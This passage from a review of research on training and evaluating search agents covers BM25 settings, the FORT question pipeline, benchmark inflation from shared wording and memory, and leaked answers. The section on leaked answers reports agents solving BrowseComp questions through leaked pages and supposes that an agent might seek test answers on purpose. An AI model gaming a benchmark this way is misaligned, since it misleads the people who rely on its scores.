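Part of the improvement came from BM25's settings. Hsu and colleagues used k₁ = 25 and b = 1 instead of the usual 0.9 and 0.4. In a document of average length, a second occurrence of a word now raises the word's contribution by 93% instead of 31%. Doubling the document's length cuts the contribution of a single occurrence by about half instead of 16%. This makes sense for BrowseComp-Plus because its documents average over 5,000 words, and one mention of a word in such a long text means little. In a test on 100 questions with GPT-5.4, the new settings raised accuracy from 64% to 82%. Hsu and colleagues had chosen the settings using 100 questions from the same benchmark,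 so the gain is probably somewhat larger than it would be elsewhere.

Pi-Serini also kept up to 1,000 results per search. Its agent saw five at first and could browse the rest, whereas earlier agents saw only five. The experiment shows that an agent can do very well with a search engine that matches only words. It doesn't show that BM25 is better than a dense retriever, because Hsu and colleagues didn't give the agent a dense retriever with the same tools.

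However, Pi-Serini's logs would be poor evidence of a learned habit, because some of the behavior, such as copying words from the question, follows from its instructions. The agent is told to search with "a concise raw query string based on the original question", to prefer short keyword searches to long rewrites, and to refine a search only when it has seen a new clue.

Returning to the question's wording can also help. Hsu and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 69.8% with the same tools. Both models sometimes searched for their own guesses. When only GPT-5.5 succeeded, it tended to drop a guess that didn't fit and return to the original clues, while Opus 4.7 often kept searching for the same wrong candidate.

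*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared grep, a tool that finds text containing an exact string or pattern, with a dense retriever on 116 questions about long chat histories. It tested ten combinations of a model and the software that runs it. When search results appeared directly in the conversation, grep did better in all ten. The smallest lead was 76.7% to 75.0%, a difference of two questions, and the largest was 86.2% to 62.9%.

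The advantage depended on how the agent received its results. When the software wrote them to a file that the agent had to open, the dense retriever won in five of the ten combinations. GPT-5.4 in Codex, using grep on the same chat histories, fell from 93.1% to 55.2%. Sen and colleagues suggest that some agents had trouble with the extra step of opening and reading the file.

Grep scored higher in all ten combinations, but its lead is also less certain than that suggests. In five of them, the agent began with 15 results from the dense retriever even when it could use only grep afterward. A second experiment appears to include the same comparison for Claude Opus 4.6. Grep led 93.1% to 83.6% in the first experiment, but the dense retriever led 92.2% to 89.7% in the second. With only 116 questions, changes of this size make the ranking unreliable.

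Together, the two studies make it plausible that agents search by keyword because it works. But both used questions that may favor it. Sen and colleagues note that the answers in their chat histories are often exact dates, numbers or phrases, and that keyword search might do worse where the evidence is less literal. The BrowseComp-Plus questions were built backward from known answers, so some of the words BM25 matched may have come from the source documents. Obfuscation should have removed many telltale words, and an agent can add names it finds while searching, so shared wording probably doesn't fully explain Pi-Serini's score. To test this, someone could run the same agent on equally hard questions written by people who didn't know the answers.

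### The missing before-and-after comparison

None of these eight studies trained the same base model on high-overlap and low-overlap tasks and then compared the queries from the two versions. Without that comparison, we can't tell from the logs whether backward-built training tasks caused any of the agents' search habits. An agent that copies from the question might have learned to do so from those tasks. But the base model might have done it already, the agent might have been instructed to do it, or copying might have worked well with the search engine whatever the training questions looked like.

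An experiment could follow Lai and colleagues in pairing two versions of each task, here with and without the source document's wording. Researchers would train one copy of a model on each version, using the same search engine, instructions and reward. They would then give both copies and the untrained model the same new questions and compare how much of their queries was copied. The comparison would be most useful after a search had revealed a name or fact the agent needed, because a good searcher should then start using it in its queries.

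If only the agent trained on high-overlap tasks copied more than the untrained model, the overlap would be the likely cause. If both trained agents copied more, and by the same amount, the cause would more likely be the search engine or the reward. If neither did, the habit would have been there before training. The researchers would need to repeat each training run several times, since two runs of reinforcement learning on the same data can produce agents that behave differently. Logging the agents' queries would be relatively easy because Pezzuti and colleagues have published software for it. Most of the work would be writing two versions of each task that differ in wording but not in difficulty.

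## Does removing shortcuts from training tasks make better agents?

Some developers have redesigned their training tasks to remove shortcuts, then checked whether agents trained on the new tasks score higher. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed attempt in *FORT-Searcher*. They identified what makes a search question easier than it looks, built a pipeline called FORT to avoid these weaknesses, and trained agents on 40,000 successful trajectories from questions it generated.

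### The cheapest route to an answer

Their theory treats a question as a set of clues, each of which a candidate answer either meets or fails. For any group of clues P, let Ans(P) be the candidates that meet every clue in P. The group is identifying if only the right answer, y*, is left:

Ans(P) = {y*}

The full set of clues is meant to identify the answer, but a smaller group of them is often enough. An agent then needs to check only that group and can skip the other clues.

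To measure that work, Deng and colleagues imagine a solver that knows nothing about the subject. It can search only with names and values from the question or from earlier results, and it answers only when the evidence confirms an identifying group of clues. If Q(P) is the smallest number of searches that can confirm the group P, this solver needs at least

Q* = the lowest Q(P) among all identifying groups

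Two quantities limit how small Q(P) can be. M(P) is the number of searches needed to collect the evidence if the solver somehow knew every search term in advance. dep(P) is the number of searches that have to happen one after another because each needs a name that an earlier one reveals. No route can be shorter than either, so

Q(P) ≥ max{M(P), dep(P)}

Suppose a question gives ten clues about a violinist. Two of them, about her years at a conservatory and a prize she won there, are enough to identify her, and one page on the conservatory's website confirms both, so M(P) is 1. If the question leaves out the conservatory's name and finding it takes a search, dep(P) is 2, so this route takes at least two searches. One search may be enough if the question names the conservatory. The other eight clues make no difference in either case.

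Q* is the minimum amount of work, though, and an agent may do far more. It doesn't know in advance which clues are enough, and it might try dozens of candidates before finding the short route. A BrowseComp question that seems in hindsight to need only two searches can still be very hard. The theory is therefore better at explaining how a long question can be easy than what makes a question hard. Nobody can calculate Q* on the open web, also, because that would require knowing every candidate that meets each clue.

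### Four kinds of shortcut

The theory leads to four risks for a question writer:

- One clue, or a small group of clues, may be enough to identify the answer.
- One page may confirm several clues at once, which lowers M(P).
- The question may contain a name, number or phrase that an agent can search for directly, which lowers dep(P).
- The model may already know the answer, so it doesn't need the evidence at all.

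Deng and colleagues give an example of each. In one, the agent had to find a year that fit four clues, including the signing of a convention on displaced persons and a grappling match in a country on the Paraná River. It searched only for the clue about an American network's first regular color broadcasts, and the results pointed to 1951. All ten content words in its query came from the question.

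Another question asks for a holding company that grew out of business ventures in Apia, the capital of Samoa. One search result named Grey Investment Group and described its interests in tourism and hospitality, so it covered several clues at once. Six of the nine content words in the query that returned this result came from the question.

The third example is about a Canadian union leader. The question describes his city and union indirectly, the city as one named after an Indigenous word for "grizzly bear" and the union through other meanings of its acronym. But it also includes his remark that people "want to work, not protest". The agent worked out the city and the union, added the remark to its query in quotation marks, and found the name Jack Munro.

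These queries come close to surface matching, especially the first, though the third also required some deciphering. The searches were sensible, since a person would probably start with the most distinctive clue too. The problem is that the tasks rewarded them so quickly. The examples are illustrations that Deng and colleagues chose, so they don't show how often this happens.

In the last example, the question leads through a Roman conqueror and a naval battle to a legendary queen. The agent proposed Cleopatra before searching, then put her name in a query.

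### How FORT closes the shortcuts

FORT starts from obscure people, places and things, preferably ones with no English Wikipedia page, so that a model is less likely to answer from memory. Where possible, it uses a loop of related items from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, so the question can describe an item through its relations without naming it.

The pipeline collects facts from Wikidata, web pages, Google Scholar, Google Maps and other databases, so that a single page is less likely to confirm them all. It gives priority to clues that fit many candidates. For Marie Curie, it would use her work at a French university rather than her Nobel Prizes in two sciences.

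It also derives new facts by combining others. Two pages might show that two artists each performed at a certain venue, giving the clue that both played at the same place. A cast list and several biographies might show that a film features at least two winners of an award. No single page has to state such a fact, so there may be no source sentence to copy wording from. This deals with shared wording earlier than obfuscation does, because it changes which facts go into the question.

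FORT then hides most of the remaining names and exact values, and a search agent tries to answer the draft question. If the agent finds the answer in fewer than 30 searches, the pipeline revises the question to remove the shortcut. If the agent fails, the pipeline makes vague clues more specific. Each draft gets at most one revision.

One draft asks for the director of a film about business schemes and a growing scam. The film's composer plays a keyboard instrument, and an aviation incident happened the year the film came out. The table shows which clues the pipeline changed.

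| Clue | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Film's length in minutes | Three digits that add up to 10 | Three digits that add up to a multiple of 5 |
| Country responsible for the shooting-down | The Soviet Union | A certain country, during the Cold War |
| Starting point of the incident | An institution with four runways | A certain international airport |

In the first version, an agent could identify the incident, and therefore the year, from the references to the Soviet Union and the runways, then use the film's length to narrow the list of films. The new version makes both steps harder. The digits of the film's length now add up to a multiple of 5 instead of exactly 10, which raises the number of possible lengths between 100 and 199 minutes from ten to twenty.

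### When the answer first appears

Because nobody can calculate Q*, Deng and colleagues use three measures from successful attempts. The first is the number of searches. The second is the round in which the right answer first appears, whether in the search results or in the agent's own text (one round can include several searches). The third is how often the agent names the right answer before any search result contains it. To check the third measure, annotators read 200 trajectories and found this behavior in 89 of the 100 that a program had flagged and in 3 of the 100 that it had not.

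On OpenSeeker questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro made 50.2 searches on average, yet the answer first appeared in round 2.5. Du and colleagues had obfuscated those questions to stop agents from finding the answer directly with keywords, but this evidently didn't remove the early routes to it. The remaining searches may have been checks or detours. A developer who looked only at the number of searches would have greatly overestimated the work needed to find the answer.

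However, the measure counts any appearance of the answer, even a chance mention on an irrelevant page, and a common answer such as a year will turn up by accident more often than an obscure name. FORT favors obscure subjects, so its answers may appear later even when the route to them isn't longer. Across annotated trajectories, the round in which the answer first appeared correlated only weakly (0.31 to 0.36) with how much work the chain of dependent searches leading to it took.

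Deng and colleagues compared FORT with six open collections of search tasks, including OpenSeeker and DeepDive, using 200 questions from each. The table shows their results for a weaker agent, Qwen3.5-397B, starting with the dataset whose answers appeared latest. All columns except the last cover only the questions the agent got right.

| Dataset | Round when answer first appears | Searches | Answer named before found | Right answers |
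|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORT | 46.9 | 141.0 | 10.7% | 60.5% |
| REDSearcher | 18.7 | 92.1 | 11.8% | 59.5% |
| DeepDive | 15.5 | 47.7 | 7.4% | 94.0% |
| OpenSeeker | 9.3 | 84.7 | 31.9% | 67.5% |
| MiroVerse-Voyager | 5.9 | 30.6 | 5.6% | 99.0% |
| InfoSeek | 5.7 | 20.6 | 2.1% | 97.5% |
| DeepResearch-9K | 3.4 | 47.8 | 27.3% | 49.5% |

DeepDive and DeepResearch-9K tasks took almost the same number of searches, but the answer appeared about 12 rounds later in DeepDive. FORT tasks were about as hard to solve as REDSearcher tasks, but their answers appeared much later. The figures depend on the agent. OpenSeeker's answers appeared in round 9.3 with this agent and in round 2.5 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. FORT's answers appeared latest with both agents.

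After drafts were repaired, the answer also appeared later in the search. Among drafts with shortcuts, the average number of searches rose from 28.7 to 55.6, and the answer first appeared in round 12.1 instead of round 5.4. Some of this increase might have happened without any repair. The pipeline selected these drafts because the agent had solved them quickly, so a second attempt at the unchanged questions would probably have taken longer on average. Running the agent twice on some unchanged drafts would show how much of the increase came from the revisions.

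### Does training on these questions help?

To test whether FORT's questions are useful for more than their length, Deng and colleagues built four training sets of 3,000 trajectories each, three from the pooled open datasets and one from FORT. They kept the teacher, search tools, base model and training method the same.

| Training data | Average searches | Round when answer first appears | BrowseComp score |
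|---|---|---|---|
| Open datasets | 30 | 4.3 | 55.7% |
| Open datasets | 65 | 7.6 | 59.7% |
| Open datasets | 100 | 10.7 | 60.7% |
| FORT | 100 | 18.9 | 63.9% |

At the same number of searches, FORT's data led to a score 3.2 points higher. This gain is modest, and smaller than the 5 points from raising the open data's average from 30 searches to 100. It is also uncertain, since with BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, the 95% interval for the difference is about −0.6 to 7.0 points if we treat the two scores as independent. Comparing the agents question by question would probably narrow this interval, but differences between training runs could widen it.

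The open set with 100 searches may also be unrepresentative. OpenSeeker's successful attempts averaged about 50 searches, so reaching 100 probably meant choosing questions on which the teacher had struggled or checked its answer many times. In that set, the teacher named the answer before finding it in 16.1% of trajectories, compared with 9.2% for FORT. FORT's questions average around 92 searches, so its set needed less selection. The sources also differ in subject, style and probably answer quality, any of which could account for a few points.

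Removing FORT's own controls avoids most of these problems, because all the questions then come from one pipeline. Deng and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on three versions:

| Version of FORT | BrowseComp score |
|---|---|
| All controls | 61.9% |
| Without loops, obscure subjects or derived facts | 58.1% |
| Also without varied sources, generic clues or vague wording | 54.9% |

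The 7-point drop is too large to attribute to the choice of test questions, since the same calculation gives an interval of about 3 to 11 points. The drop is fairly good evidence that the controls make the data more useful for BrowseComp.

The 7-point difference is weaker evidence that shortcuts were the reason. Without the controls, questions took 30.7 searches on average instead of 92.3. In the open datasets, a similar reduction in searches came with a 5-point drop, so less practice at long searches could explain much of the difference. Closing a shortcut usually makes a search longer, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Researchers could compare equally long trajectories from the full pipeline and the version without the controls, much as Deng and colleagues did with the open data.

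They also didn't compare how the trained agents worded their searches. An agent trained on FORT might copy less from the question, or it might copy just as much but be more persistent when that fails.

### The cost of vague clues

FORT has five ways to disguise a name or number:

- It can give a broader category, so that Harvard becomes an Ivy League university.
- It can give a range, so that 1863 becomes the second half of the nineteenth century.
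- It can describe the form of a word or date, so that Hannah becomes someone whose given name is a palindrome.
- It can turn a number into a puzzle, so that 17,921 becomes a five-digit prime whose digits add up to 20.
- It can rule out an alternative, so that Canada becomes a North American country that doesn't border Mexico.

Of the three controls that Deng and colleagues removed individually, this vagueness had the largest effect. Without it, the agent's accuracy rose from 64.2% to 78.8%, and the answer first appeared in round 9.3 instead of round 16.1. The answer first appeared in round 14.2 without derived facts and in round 13.0 without the preference for obscure subjects. But vagueness may lower accuracy partly by leaving some questions badly specified, so that the agent finds a reasonable answer that doesn't match the stored one.

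An audit gives an idea of how common this is. Three annotators checked 50 questions from each of three groups: drafts that needed no revision, drafts with repaired shortcuts, and drafts the agent could solve only after revision. The table shows the share of questions with only one plausible answer and the share worded clearly enough not to lead to another answer.

| Group | Only one answer | Clear wording |
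|---|---|---|
| No revision needed | 94% | 92% |
| Shortcuts, before repair | 96% | 98% |
| Shortcuts, after repair | 92% | 92% |
| Unsolved, before revision | 72% | 74% |
| Unsolved, after revision | 90% | 88% |

Repairing shortcuts may have made the questions slightly less clear, although the fall from 98% to 92% is only three questions. Over a quarter of the initially unsolved drafts had more than one plausible answer. Revision fixed most of those that the annotators saw, but they saw only revised drafts that the agent could solve, and it still failed on 60% of the initially unsolved group. Questions the agent fails do little harm in imitation training, which uses only successful trajectories. But if a question has two good answers, reinforcement learning could penalize an agent for finding the one that isn't marked correct. Many of the draft questions that people wrote for BrowseComp-ZH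 also had more than one plausible answer.

Vague clues can also create a new artifact. Hardly anyone looks for a film by the sum of the digits in its length, or writes about "a certain institution" in "a certain year". An agent trained on 40,000 trajectories for questions like this could learn to treat that style as a sign that an answer exists, that every clue is true and that the subject is obscure. It could also become very good at decoding riddles, which would help on BrowseComp but be of little use to most people. Deng and colleagues didn't test for either effect, but the K-BrowseComp classifier showed that machine-written questions can be easy to recognize from their text.

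A pipeline can hide names without making the question vague. *Clearing the FoG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds questions for agents that look up facts in a knowledge graph. It starts with a simple question and replaces a name in it with a smaller question whose answer is that name. For example, "Which river flows through Dresden?" could become "Which river flows through the city where the Semper Opera House stands?" The pipeline makes up to two such replacements, so a question can have up to three steps.

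A program then checks that the facts used still lead to the answer. It also discards the question if some of the named starting points would narrow down the answers as well as all of them. This is close to checking whether a smaller group of clues would identify the answer, which Deng and colleagues can't do exactly on the web. A program can count the remaining answers in a knowledge graph because the graph contains a fixed list of facts. The guarantee applies only inside the graph, since a web page might still offer a shorter route.

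Some real searches are vague, too, such as an attempt to find a half-remembered congressional hearing. Abdalla and colleagues used their low-overlap queries to train a retriever for this kind of search. On their benchmark's tasks about tweets and math solutions, BM25 scored 0.000 and 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1, so shared words were almost no help. After another model reordered its results, their retriever scored 0.177 and 0.171, compared with 0.141 and 0.161 for a search agent based on GPT-5.2. The lead on the math task is small enough that it could be due to chance. They also designed the training queries to match the benchmark's types of query, and they don't claim that the retriever would handle other types. Their results suggest that developers can train a search tool to rely less on shared wording if they know what kind of vague request to expect.

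### Do the gains carry over to ordinary questions?

For their main results, Deng and colleagues trained Qwen models to imitate DeepSeek V4 Pro on FORT questions. The table shows the models' scores before and after training.

| Model size | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | WideSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 billion | 62.9 → 83.3 | 63.2 → 83.6 | 82.7 → 87.0 | 62.3 → 74.1 |
| 9 billion | 57.4 → 75.2 | 55.4 → 75.6 | 78.9 → 82.7 | 58.4 → 63.5 |
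| 4 billion | 53.2 → 74.4 | 40.3 → 74.6 | 78.0 → 81.0 | 53.3 → 57.9 |

The largest gains, of 18 to 34 points, are on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH, which were also built backward from known answers. Gains were 5 to 12 points on WideSearch, where agents must fill in tables of many items, a task less like those in FORT. Scores on xbench-DeepSearch rose by only 3 to 4 points, but they were already high. We would expect this pattern if part of the benefit came from practicing the same type of question as the test.

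The improvement can't all be due to closing shortcuts. The teacher scores 84.4% on BrowseComp, and a model that imitates a much better searcher usually improves. On the two BrowseComp tests, agents could also restart up to five times if they ran out of turns. Without restarts, FORT training raised BrowseComp scores by 5.3 to 18.9 points, depending on the model.

In *SearchGym*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) test more directly whether training on backward-built tasks carries over to other tasks. They invented a world of about 3,600 people, organizations and other entities, had a language model write a page about each, and generated 41,000 questions from the connections between them. Since the world is fictional, an agent can't answer from memory. They trained agents on these questions alone, using reinforcement learning, and then tested the agents on several existing datasets.

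The table compares results on Natural Questions, which uses real Google queries, and HotpotQA, whose questions were built backward from known answers. In the single-search method, the model receives one set of search results and answers without searching again. Unlike the SearchGym agents, Search-R1 had trained on questions from both datasets.

| Base model | Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
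|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Single search | 34.9% | 29.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1, best version | 53.1% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SearchGym | 53.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Single search | 55.9% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | SearchGym | 50.5% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Single search | 54.5% | 45.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | SearchGym | 53.3% | 67.6% |

An agent built on Qwen2.5-7B and trained only on invented questions did as well on real Google queries as one trained on them. This is good evidence that tasks built backward from known answers can teach search skills that carry over to questions written in a different style, and that training on such tasks doesn't inevitably leave an agent dependent on the question writer's wording.

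The newer models show the limits of this result. Training raised their HotpotQA scores by 15 to 22 points but didn't improve their scores on Natural Questions, where the 4-billion-parameter model scored 5 points lower than with a single search. Training may have taught it to search too much for simple questions, or there may have been little left to learn, since one or two searches are usually enough for Natural Questions. Natural Questions can show whether training made an agent worse at simple requests, but not whether skill at long searches carries over to hard questions from people who don't know the answer.

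Sun and colleagues also tested on WikiWebQuestions, a version of WebQuestions for Wikidata, whose questions come from real searches. The questions in GTSQA are machine-generated. Their reward credits an agent for each supporting fact it retrieves, which is possible because the pipeline records those facts as it writes the question. The table gives F1 scores for three agents, all using the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. KG-R1 is an earlier agent from another team.

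| Agent | WikiWebQuestions | GTSQA |
|---|---|---|
| KG-R1 | 64.5 | 46.1 |
| FoG without the evidence reward | 63.9 | 46.0 |
| FoG | 66.4 | 48.7 |

The evidence reward raised the scores by about the same amount on real searches as on machine-generated questions. Without it, FoG had no advantage over KG-R1, so the new questions seem to have helped mainly by making the reward possible. Building tasks backward provides the supporting facts that the reward needs, whereas working them out for an existing question takes a lot of work. However, the table doesn't isolate the effect of the synthetic questions, because the agents also learned from existing training questions in the imitation stage.

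Training on backward-built tasks can also carry over between subjects and search tools. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues had an agent explore a collection of documents from a starting point such as a name or a user's query, then write a question and grading criteria from what it found. They used such tasks on general, financial and scientific topics to train a 4-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, with no teacher model to imitate. During training, the model searched only stored web pages. In a comparison on the live web, training on stored pages raised accuracy from 27.5% to 38.2%, while training with live searches raised it to 35.4%.

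Across ten benchmarks, the final agent averaged 49.3, compared with 39.6 for the best earlier open agent. It scored 57.8% on FinSearchComp, a test of financial research, and 39.0% on FrontierScience-Research. Training on science and finance also improved its results in other subjects. Ai2, the institute that led the work, reports in its announcement *Introducing DR Tulu 2* that as few as 100 questions were enough to improve an agent on a new kind of research task. These results are good evidence that backward-built tasks teach more than shortcuts. But the benchmarks, which include BrowseComp (44.6%), were written to test AI systems, so a higher average doesn't show how well the agent would handle questions from people who need the answers.

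Chen and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that training with a weaker search engine made the agent more persistent and more accurate on the live web than training with a stronger dense retriever. The theory behind FORT may explain this. The easiest route to an answer depends on the search engine as well as the question, so a weaker engine could remove some shortcuts even if the tasks stay the same. Another possible explanation is that the agent learned to keep searching after a poor result, which would help whether or not the original tasks had shortcuts.

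## How far could benchmark scores overstate an agent's competence?

A benchmark score is an average, so it depends on how many of the tasks happen to suit the agent. In an invented example, one agent gets 90% of high-overlap tasks and 40% of low-overlap tasks right, while another gets 75% of both right. The table shows how each does on a benchmark where 80% of the tasks have high overlap, and in ordinary use, where 30% do.

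| Agent | Benchmark | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 80% | 55% |
| Steady | 75% | 75% |

Anyone choosing by the benchmark would pick the wrong agent. More generally,

overstatement = (h_B − h_U) × (a_H − a_L)

where h_B and h_U are the shares of high-overlap tasks on the benchmark and in use, and a_H and a_L are the agent's accuracy on high- and low-overlap tasks. For the uneven agent, this is 0.5 × 50, or 25 points. If either difference is zero, so is the overstatement.

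Even if an agent hasn't learned a habit of surface matching, a_H will usually be somewhat higher than a_L, because search engines that match words make high-overlap tasks easier. Such a habit would widen the gap.

### Why a matching test set hides the gap

Developers often test an agent on new tasks from the pipeline that produced its training data. Suppose the uneven agent started at 85% on high-overlap tasks and 60% on low-overlap ones, and training moved it to 90% and 40%. Its benchmark score would be 80% both before and after, because a 5-point gain on four-fifths of the tasks cancels a 20-point loss on the rest. In ordinary use, where 30% of tasks have high overlap, its accuracy would have dropped from 67.5% to 55%. If 90% of the benchmark's tasks had high overlap, the score would have risen from 82.5% to 85%.

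The integration model trained only on backward problems showed how large such a gap can get. Testing on a different benchmark helps only if people wrote its questions differently. Many training pipelines imitate BrowseComp, so a high BrowseComp score is not an independent check on what agents learned from those pipelines.

### How many BrowseComp questions could word matching solve?

Benchmark scores can't overstate an agent's competence by much if few of the questions give their sources away. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough way to estimate how many do in BrowseComp. In its system, SIRA, a language model predicts words that a relevant document would contain but the question doesn't. SIRA drops any that are missing from the collection or too common in it, adds the rest to the question, and runs a single BM25 search.

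On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, SIRA's answer coverage (the share of questions for which the retrieved text contains the answer) with this one search exceeded the results of agents trained with reinforcement learning. However, retrieving a text that contains the answer is easier than giving it. BrowseComp questions were much harder. Yang and colleagues selected 232 that can be answered from Wikipedia and searched about 25.6 million Wikipedia documents. Recall was 9.70% for the top result and 36.14% for the top 100.

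If about 10% of BrowseComp questions are solvable this way, agents do 50 points better on them, and no such questions come up in ordinary use, the benchmark overstates competence by 5 points. That could be too high, because SIRA's query included words the model had predicted, and copying the question alone would probably find less. It could also be too low, because an agent can search for one distinctive clue at a time. Still, the estimate suggests that shared wording isn't the main reason for high BrowseComp scores. This makes sense, since the question writers had to check that simple searches didn't reveal the answer. Many synthetic training sets and smaller benchmarks have no such check.

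### Answers from memory

Memory probably inflates BrowseComp scores more than wording does. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports three experiments on this, followed by a new benchmark.

In the first experiment, models answered without tools, and a question counted as solved if at least one of four attempts was right. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of BrowseComp questions this way, but it was an outlier among the six models compared. The other five solved between 19.7% and 25.5%. Allowing four attempts also gives a model more chances to guess.

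The second experiment used BrowseComp-Plus, which has a fixed collection of documents. The researchers removed every document that supported an answer and let the agents search the rest. The six models solved 6.2% of the questions on average, compared with 26.1% without search. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The researchers conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses and do badly when they find no confirmation. But an agent that relied heavily on memory should have kept its remembered answer. The drop shows that agents often gave up correct answers when the documents didn't support them, which is partly what we would want from a careful searcher. Some of the remaining documents were also misleading.

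The third experiment traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries came from the model's own reasoning, not from search results, and the share exceeded 60% in later rounds. When a search found supporting evidence, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. The researchers had no separate category for words taken from the question, so these figures don't measure surface matching. Searching to check a guess can also be sensible, as it was for the agent that checked one state capital after another.

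To remove the advantage of memory, the researchers had annotators write 335 new questions. Each depends on at least one fact published in the previous 90 days, from sources such as sports results, earthquake records and software vulnerability reports. The researchers left out widely reported events and dropped any question that one of three other annotators could solve within 30 minutes. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. The table shows how some of the 11 models scored with tools, averaged over four attempts.

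| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |

The abstract describes the drop as roughly 25 to 40 points, but individual models' scores fell by 13.8 to 35.8 points, with an average of 28.6. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last place to sixth, and MiniMax M2.5, which had memorized the most, came last. The same three models led both tests, so BrowseComp still identified the best searchers fairly well.

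Shared wording probably doesn't explain the drop, because the annotators built these questions backward too, starting from a known event, researching it and disguising the clues. One question refers to the World Health Organization as an agency whose acronym is also a question word. The researchers didn't measure overlap on either benchmark, so LiveBrowseComp could have less of it. But that should also have made its questions harder for people, and a separate group of annotators did about equally well on both, solving 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp ones.

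Memory may not account for the whole drop. GLM 5.1 lost 34.1 points, although it could answer only 23.3% of BrowseComp-Plus questions from memory in four attempts. It might have remembered facts that helped it decode clues even when it didn't know the final answer. The agents' search tools might also have been worse at finding recent, obscure pages than the search engines people used.

Whether remembered answers count as inflation depends on what the score is for. Someone who only wants the right answer doesn't care whether the agent already knew it, but the score is misleading for someone who asks about recent events or private documents.

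A similar gap appeared earlier in coding. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) compares SWE-bench, a benchmark of software problems, with a newer set. Under identical settings, the success rate was 43.20% on the old problems, while the best rate on the new ones was 19.25%. Both sets use problem reports from GitHub, so this gap also has more to do with how new the problems are than with how they are worded.

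### Answers leaked onto the web

An agent can also find a web page that reveals a benchmark's answers. Anthropic corrected its published BrowseComp results for Claude Opus 4.6 after an improved detection method flagged 11 questions that a team of agents had solved in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the agents still got eight right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, five of the 11 flagged answers stayed correct, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

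These corrections are far smaller than the drops on LiveBrowseComp, though they cover only the additional cases the improved method caught. They also show that subtracting every leaked answer would lower scores too much, because the agents could solve many of those questions without the leak. An agent that recognizes a question as part of a test might deliberately look for the answers, which would make leaks more common.

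### An overlap audit that is easy to misread

Few benchmark developers measure shared wording. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) introduces an exception, MADQA, a set of 2,250 questions that people wrote about 800 PDF documents. Its developers removed common words from each question, then searched all 18,619 pages for the remaining words and phrases, counting a page as a match if it contained at least one.

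| Searched for | Median pages matched | Matches that were evidence pages | Evidence pages found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 4,125 | 0.03% | 99% |
| Two-word phrases | 24 | 2.6% | 86% |
| Three-word phrases | 1 | 1.9% | 51% |

The results for two-word phrases seem almost to contradict the developers' conclusion that the questions require semantic understanding and that keyword matching isn't enough. The median of 24 matching pages is about 0.13% of the collection, few enough for an agent to look through easily. A matching page was several hundred times more likely to be an evidence page than one chosen at random. Precision was only 2.6%, but that matters little to an agent that can read the pages it finds.

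The audit also ignores ranking. BM25 would rank pages that share several phrases with the question, or one very rare phrase, above the others, so the right page would often be near the top of those 24. But we can't conclude that 86% of the evidence is among the first 24 search results, because for half of the questions the phrases matched at least 24 pages, and some of the evidence pages may have been among hundreds of matches.

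The developers' own experiments also suggest that the questions contain effective search keywords. People using a BM25 search tool answered about half of the test questions correctly after a single query. Gemini 3 Pro, with the same tool, didn't use the keywords especially well at first and answered only about 12% correctly after one query, but both eventually reached 82.2%.

Much of this overlap may be harmless. One question is about how long a sale of pianos at the New Virginia Hotel was supposed to last. Searching for the hotel's name probably turns up the right newspaper page, but anyone who wanted to know about the sale would mention the hotel. The audit shows that shared wording could help a lot on MADQA. To find out whether it inflates scores, the developers would need to compare this overlap with the overlap in questions from people who hadn't seen the documents.

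### Searching for agents instead of documents

Wu, Mammadli and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSearchBench*, made a similar comparison outside web search. Their benchmark gives a search system a task and tests whether it can find a capable AI agent among 9,759 from public platforms. To decide which agents were suitable, they ran candidates on the tasks and had a language model grade the results.

GPT-5.2 wrote 2,952 task queries from the agents' documentation, then 259 broader descriptions that each covered a group of related queries, such as "Monitor, summarize, and compare news and web sources." Wu and colleagues also tried questions from two outside benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam and the Finance Agent Benchmark, whose writers had never seen the agents' documentation. The table shows NDCG for the top 20 results. BGE is a general dense retriever, and ToolRet is a retriever trained to find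 tools.

| Queries | BM25 | BGE | ToolRet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from documentation | 0.227 | 0.261 | 0.289 |
| Abstract descriptions | 0.108 | 0.161 | 0.172 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.028 | 0.194 | 0.225 |
| Finance Agent Benchmark | 0.049 | 0.233 | 0.198 |

All three systems did best on queries written from the documentation, but BM25's scores dropped far more on other queries. They were 88% lower on Humanity's Last Exam and 78% lower on the finance questions, compared with 26% and 11% lower for BGE.

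Wu and colleagues say the scores were lower on outside questions because the collection may not contain a suitable agent for them. That would hurt all three systems, so it doesn't explain why BM25 lost so much more. They also say that their machine-written queries preserve the order of the methods, but this isn't quite true of BM25 and BGE. When only the top result counted, BM25 was slightly ahead on the documentation queries, 32.4% to 31.8%, but far behind on Humanity's Last Exam, 4.2% to 20.8%.

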